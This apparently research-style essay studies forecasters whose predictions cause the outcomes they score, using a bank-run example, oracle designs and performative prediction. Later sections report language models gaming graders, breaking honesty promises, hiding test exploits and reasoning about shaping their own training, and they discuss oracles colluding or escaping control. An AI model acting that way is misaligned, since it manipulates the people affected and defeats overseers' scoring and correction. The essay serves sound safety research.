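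But two forecasters that lie together score zero, just as they would if both were honest, so any benefit from outside the scoring system could make lying worthwhile. Each could still score higher by breaking the agreement, though the agreement is easier to keep if they expect to meet again. Two copies that always give the same answer couldn't break it. Every report would then tie, which would remove the response incentive as a constant reward does. Hudson's training avoids this by treating the rival's forecast as fixed whenever it updates the model.

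### Restricting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which chooses from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the simplest version, it can answer only "yes" or "no". For longer answers, the designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to release the oracle, and allow only shorter answers. People read every answer, and the oracle is rewarded for the answers' effect or accuracy in the real world.

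The path from the report through the readers to the outcome remains, so the diagram still admits a control incentive, but the restriction limits how the oracle can influence the outcome. If the bank forecaster could report only figures up to 0.89, it could never start a run. Its best reports would again be 0.10 and 0.40, and the evidence would regain its response incentive.

To set the limit, the designers have to know how high a forecast must be to start a run. If they set it at 0.95, the forecaster would publish 0.95 for every bank and start a run each time. A shorter list of answers isn't necessarily safer, because a single word may be enough to ruin a bank, even if it is unlikely to persuade anyone to release an oracle. Suppose the only answers are "yes, it will fail", scored as 1.00, and "no", scored as 0.00, and a "yes" frightens depositors. For a sound bank, the expected penalty is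 0.10 for "no" and 0.01 for "yes", so the forecaster always says yes.

People can act on a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before judging it, which a counterfactual oracle doesn't allow. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which research project to fund. The designers could fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly selected project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

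The reward must cover only one answer at a time. Otherwise, one or more oracles could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Suppose designers consider a five-bit answer safe, which allows 32 possible answers, but want to choose among 1,024. They might ask two oracles for five bits each. If they have to read both parts before they can reward either oracle, the two could cooperate on a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and rewarding the first part before asking for the second.

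### Comparing the methods

The table compares the methods as applied to forecasts that people read.

| Method | What changes | Response incentive on the evidence | Control incentive on the outcome | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | The score ignores effects through chosen variables | Kept | Removed if the model covers every route to the outcome | May need a counterfactual that no experiment can reveal |
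| Exponential scoring rule | Some errors cost far more than others | Can disappear, as for the published bank | Kept | Very uneven training, and no general solution for three or more outcomes |
| Bonus for survival | The score favours one outcome | Kept for sound and weak banks | Kept, but favours survival | Designers must decide which outcome is better |
| Joint scoring | The outcome's effect on the forecasters' scores cancels out | Kept for the chosen action | Removed in the honest equilibrium | Needs shared information and no collusion |
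| Low-bandwidth oracle | The forecaster has fewer possible reports | Depends on the allowed answers | Possible, but with less influence | Designers must know which answers are safe |

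## When a clean diagram fails to predict what a trained forecaster does

The judgments of each design so far assume that the diagram is accurate and that the forecaster scores as well as it can. A trained forecaster can behave differently for three reasons. The diagram may be wrong or may not settle which incentives the forecaster has, training may continue on outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and the trained system may pursue something other than its score.

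### What the graph leaves undecided

When a path is present, the graphical criteria show only that an incentive is possible. Carey points out that nobody has yet established how often models with that graph have the incentive. There may be a theorem like the one for d-separation, where an open path makes two variables dependent in almost every model.

Even with that theorem, we could conclude little about manipulation, because a model can have a control incentive in the formal sense when the forecaster does better by avoiding runs, as in the earlier version where 59% of runs are fatal.

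A missing path is reassuring only if the diagram's arrows are right, and data may not reveal whether they are. In one of Carey's examples, a decision D is 0 or 1, and a variable W copies it. The utility is either W + D or 2D. Both equal 0 when D is 0 and 2 when D is 1, so an experiment that varied only D would give the same results for both. But if someone forces W to 0 while D stays at 1, the utility falls to 1 in the first version and stays at 2 in the second. Only the first has a control incentive on W. Likewise, an auditor who wants to know whether depositors' fear causes failures has to calm the depositors while keeping the forecast published.

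The criteria are most useful when experts know what affects what but not how strongly, which is often true of the parts that designers built themselves. If designers have plenty of experimental data, they may be able to directly calculate the effects they care about. Some situations don't fit a fixed graph. For example, if a high forecast pushes a bank into a merger before the year ends, there may be no outcome to score.

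### One machine, two diagrams

People who agree on every physical fact about a machine can still draw different diagrams of it, because they have to decide which part counts as the agent. Carey's example, which the thesis credits to Paul Christiano, is the system mentioned earlier that picks the action with the highest estimated reward. This system is a *Q-learner*, which learns from experience how much reward each action brings in each situation.

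A bank forecaster of this kind could keep a table with an estimated score for every combination of evidence and report. After enough published forecasts, a report of 0.99 would have the highest estimated score for a sound bank.

As before, the diagram admits a control incentive on the outcome if the agent is the whole learner and its utility is the actual score, but not if the agent is only the lookup step and its utility is the table entry. Carey adds that the harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the objective in either case.

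The two diagrams predict different behaviour when the world changes. Suppose depositors stop reading the newspaper. If the table keeps updating, the entry for 0.99 falls to about −0.882 and the forecaster goes back to publishing 0.10, as the whole-learner diagram predicts. If the developers have frozen the table, the forecaster keeps publishing 0.99, as the lookup diagram predicts. But a safety analysis needs the whole-learner diagram even for a frozen table, because only that diagram explains why the table favours reports that start bank runs.

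Adding the estimates to the diagram as a second decision, with its own penalty for errors, doesn't help. Carey finds that the same variables still meet the criterion. The results of more principled methods for identifying the decisions in a system still depend on which variables the modeller treats as causal mechanisms.

In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues argue that a system's utility is "a kind of fiction" once learning has stopped, because the system no longer receives rewards. They still consider the concept worth keeping if it predicts what the system does.

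### Retraining on outcomes that forecasts have influenced

A forecaster trained once on old files acts as if its reports had no effect. But when its accuracy declines, developers usually retrain it on newer files, including files on banks whose forecasts the newspaper printed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which predictions change the environment that produces new data, and developers retrain the model on that data. Retraining creates a path from this year's report, through depositors and the outcome, to next year's training data and then to next year's report.

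Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out where such a cycle can lead. They assume that releasing the same model always produces data with the same distribution. A model's *performative risk* is its average penalty on the data that its own release produces. This gives two different meanings to "the best model":

- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest average penalty on the data it produces, when every rival is judged on that same data. Retraining leaves it unchanged.
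- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, when every rival is judged on the data that the rival itself would produce.

The optimal model therefore gets credit for producing data that are easier to predict, and the stable model does not.

The biased-coin example works equally well for banks. Suppose a risky bank fails with probability 0.70 if nobody reads a forecast. Printing a forecast of q changes this probability to 0.70 + 0.2(q − 0.50), so a forecast above 0.50 makes failure somewhat more likely.

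| How the developers choose the forecast | Forecast | Failure risk once printed | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to old files | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Retrain until nothing changes (stable) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Minimise performative risk (optimal) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the forecast from 0.70 to 0.74, then to 0.748, and so on towards 0.75. The optimal forecast is less accurate than this stable one, but it has a lower penalty because it makes the bank's failure more certain.

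Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the penalty is smooth and strongly convex (curving upward at least as fast as some parabola) and the data change slowly enough as the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the earlier Covid-19 example, where a high forecast keeps cases low and a low forecast lets them rise, retraining would alternate between high and low forecasts forever.

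They also prove that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. The bank example from the first section does not meet the condition on the data, because depositors' behaviour jumps at a forecast of 0.90. Honest reporting and publishing 0.99 for every bank are both stable in that example, but only publishing 0.99 is optimal, with a far lower penalty.

Much of the research on performative prediction treats a gap like this as a fault in the stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data they induce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that stable models can have very poor performative risk, and recommends minimising that risk directly. For the bank, this amounts to advice to start runs. The advice makes sense only if people don't mind how the forecaster makes events predictable,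 or have checked that the more predictable outcome is also better.

Retraining alone doesn't reward a forecaster for starting runs, and neither do the earlier methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the report. That reward can come from any step that compares forecasters by how well each one did after its release.

### Selection by an outer loop

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* tested such a step in 2020. The paper calls an incentive for a behaviour *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

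In the simplest experiment, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its penalty is squared error. The intended answer is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the current penalty but can reduce later penalties by more than that. Ordinary training minimizes only the current penalty, and learners trained this way almost never learned to do this.

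The researchers then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the training settings. The penalty was the same as before, but many learners now sacrificed accuracy in one round to make the next one easier. This happened more often in large populations and when replacements were frequent.

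In another experiment, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The learner is trained to maximise only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. With the outer loop it often cooperated, even when the loop replaced learners after every round and had no longer a time horizon than the learner.

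The paper's explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperators tend to have higher current rewards. The same correlation can bias a Q-learner with no outer loop toward cooperation. It usually repeats its last move, so cooperation mostly earns it 0 and defection mostly earns it −0.5. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, so an objective that counts only present reward does not guarantee that a learner will act only for present reward.

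The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its investment. In the earlier regulator example, a rival would forecast the second bank, so exaggerating the first report would help the rival.

Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in both small experiments, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. In that simulation, the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. When equally accurate learners were compared, the outer loop caused extra change only among those that were more than 60% accurate.

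The researchers built these incentives into small artificial environments, so the results don't show how often real training reveals such an incentive. They do show that the training procedure can change behaviour even when the score stays the same. A diagram of a single report and its score would look the same with or without the outer loop.

### Would a pure predictor learn to use its influence?

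None of these learners needed to understand its own influence. But a system trained only to predict might also come to understand that influence and exploit it. Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* imagines a general prediction machine with this problem, and readers disagreed about whether such a machine would ever recognise itself in its model of the world.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that by default the machine might learn that the world contains a device whose predictions tend to come true, but would treat that device like any other object. It would have no built-in knowledge of its own workings, just as people aren't born knowing neuroscience. It also couldn't use its answer as a clue to the outcome, because it would still be working the answer out.

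In the comments, Evan Hubinger objects that machine learning favours simple models. If fitting the data requires a predictor to represent itself, the simpler model would use one copy of its prediction process both to make predictions and to describe the device, and so would identify the device with itself. John_Maxwell replies that training data seldom describe the model being trained, and compares the argument to expecting a compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code.

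Lukas Finnveden makes a different argument, based on selection. If predictions affect the data used to evaluate them, training will favour a model that happens to find self-fulfilling answers, because it will have a lower penalty. Finnveden agrees that if developers train the model only on data it cannot affect and then freeze it, it probably won't learn to favour self-fulfilling answers.

Finnveden's distinction seems more important than whether the forecaster has self-knowledge, because a forecaster selected for its published results can learn to start runs without understanding why high forecasts score well.

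Demski adds that a self-fulfilling pattern can develop even when nothing is searching for one. If someone often asks a predictor what they will do next and tends to follow its answers, their behaviour becomes more regular. The predictor learns this regularity, and its next answers reinforce it. If the predictor learns to anticipate this drift, it may "jump ahead" to its endpoint. In the retraining example, such a forecaster would print 0.75 immediately instead of approaching it over several rounds.

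A 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Carey cites, gives some reason to expect capable forecasters to learn about their influence. It implies that an agent able to achieve its goals under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must know that environment's causal structure. But Carey notes that real systems aren't that general. Such knowledge also need not be harmful, since Scientist AI is designed to forecast the effects of its own answers without gaining from those effects.

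### Systems that learn to pursue the grade

Training may also produce a system that relies on a clue that only happens to correlate with the outcome. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. A bank forecaster could similarly learn to recognise which regional office prepared a file. It would score well as long as one office handled mostly weak banks, and the diagram would still show a path from the evidence to the report.

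Their own study concerns *reward-seeking*, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers change the model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. This resembles the test for a response, except that they change a belief.

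The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe both preferences because a helpful model that learned only the grader's might reasonably assume that users want the same thing. The researchers leave the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may recognise the test.

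To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for each version. The researchers then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader more, while their preferences among users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

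In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

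Changing the grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Training that taught gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. So this kind of training doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, and the amount or variety of training may matter.

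*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason in a toy mathematical model, where more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Intuitively, a habit that suits one task is reinforced only on that task, while working out what the grader will reward can help on all of them. In the model, enough variety makes such reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests of it on several training procedures and models. Such measurements could eventually show whether forecasting questions favour reward-seeking as much as coding tasks do.

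For now, the evidence applies only partly to forecasters. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they chose coding partly because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest where developers apply the most reinforcement learning. The language-model forecasters described earlier also learned from automatic scores, but they were forecasting past events, so they could not improve a score by influencing an outcome.

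The same method could test a bank forecaster. One copy would learn from documents that its developers score only unread forecasts, and the other would learn that they score printed forecasts. Both sets of documents would say that the developers want honest forecasts. A reward-seeking forecaster that understood how depositors react to forecasts would report 0.10 for a sound bank in the first case and 0.99 in the second. A forecaster that followed its developers' wishes would report 0.10 in both.

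Reward-seeking can make a diagram better or worse at predicting behaviour. The diagram assumes that the forecaster maximises its score, which a reward-seeker tries to do. In a counterfactual oracle, a reward-seeker would have no reason to start a run if it believed the developers scored only unread answers. If it wrongly believed that printed answers counted, it might publish 0.99 despite the clean diagram. If it learned that the developers had stopped scoring, it would also have no reason to be accurate.

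A reward-seeker will also look for routes to the score that the designer left out of the diagram. Højmark and colleagues describe a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The equivalent in a forecaster's diagram would be a new path from the report to the scorer's files.

Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal such aims. When Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

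### Aims that reach beyond one answer

A trained forecaster might aim for something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A forecaster might, for example, aim to be the version its developers choose to release. The diagram would then need a node for the developers' choice, even if the score for each question depended only on that question.

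Some models already reason about how their actions might affect later training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally does this without prompting. It sometimes reasons that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely. In their examples, the model appears to believe that the goals it is protecting match its developers' intentions, but the same reasoning could help a model preserve goals that don't.

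For a forecaster, this would mean choosing a report partly for its effect on the next version's parameters. Scoring every question separately removes the reward for doing so, but a system whose aims already extend beyond the current question might do it anyway. These observations come from transcripts of standard evaluations. They show that a model can reason this way, but they don't show that a forecaster has distorted its answers as a result.

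### Readers who anticipate the policy

People can also react to a forecaster without reading its answers. Carey warns that if other agents observe a system's policy and respond strategically, the policies can influence one another in ways that the causal graph doesn't show. This may create an incentive that the single-agent criteria would rule out.

Suppose the forecaster reports on Monday whether a bank will fail by Friday, and the newspaper prints the report on Saturday. The outcome is settled before anyone reads the report, so the diagram has no path from the report to the outcome. But depositors know how the forecaster works, so if it reports 0.99 for every bank, they expect a run on Saturday and withdraw their money on Thursday to get ahead of it. The bank then fails by Friday with probability 0.99.

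Secretly replacing Monday's report with 0.10 would change nothing, because the depositors haven't seen it. The forecaster therefore has no control incentive on the outcome under the formal definition. But always reporting 0.99 scores much better than the honest policy.

Both policies can persist because each is an equilibrium. Depositors who expect honest reports stay calm, which makes honesty score best, while depositors who expect 0.99 run, which makes 0.99 score best. Training that adjusts reports while depositors' expectations stay fixed gives the forecaster no incentive to switch policies. Developers who try out whole policies, wait for depositors to adjust and keep the policy with the lowest penalty will choose the one that causes runs.

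Random erasures don't solve this problem. If depositors expect the newspaper to print 0.99 in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, they will withdraw before they learn whether the report was erased. The outcome then depends on the oracle's policy even when the report is erased, though not on the erased report itself. The designer has to keep the policy from affecting depositors, or give it a separate node in the diagram, as in the earlier example of banks that adapt to a known rule.

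Considering other people's interests can also rule incentives out. The single-agent criteria allow for any reaction by readers, including foolish ones. Carey suggests that a criterion for several agents could exclude some of these reactions by assuming that everyone responds sensibly to everyone else. If insurance fully covered every deposit and early withdrawal cost depositors their interest, sensible depositors would leave their money in the bank whatever the newspaper printed. The graph would still contain a path from the report to the outcome, but the forecaster could not use it to start a run.
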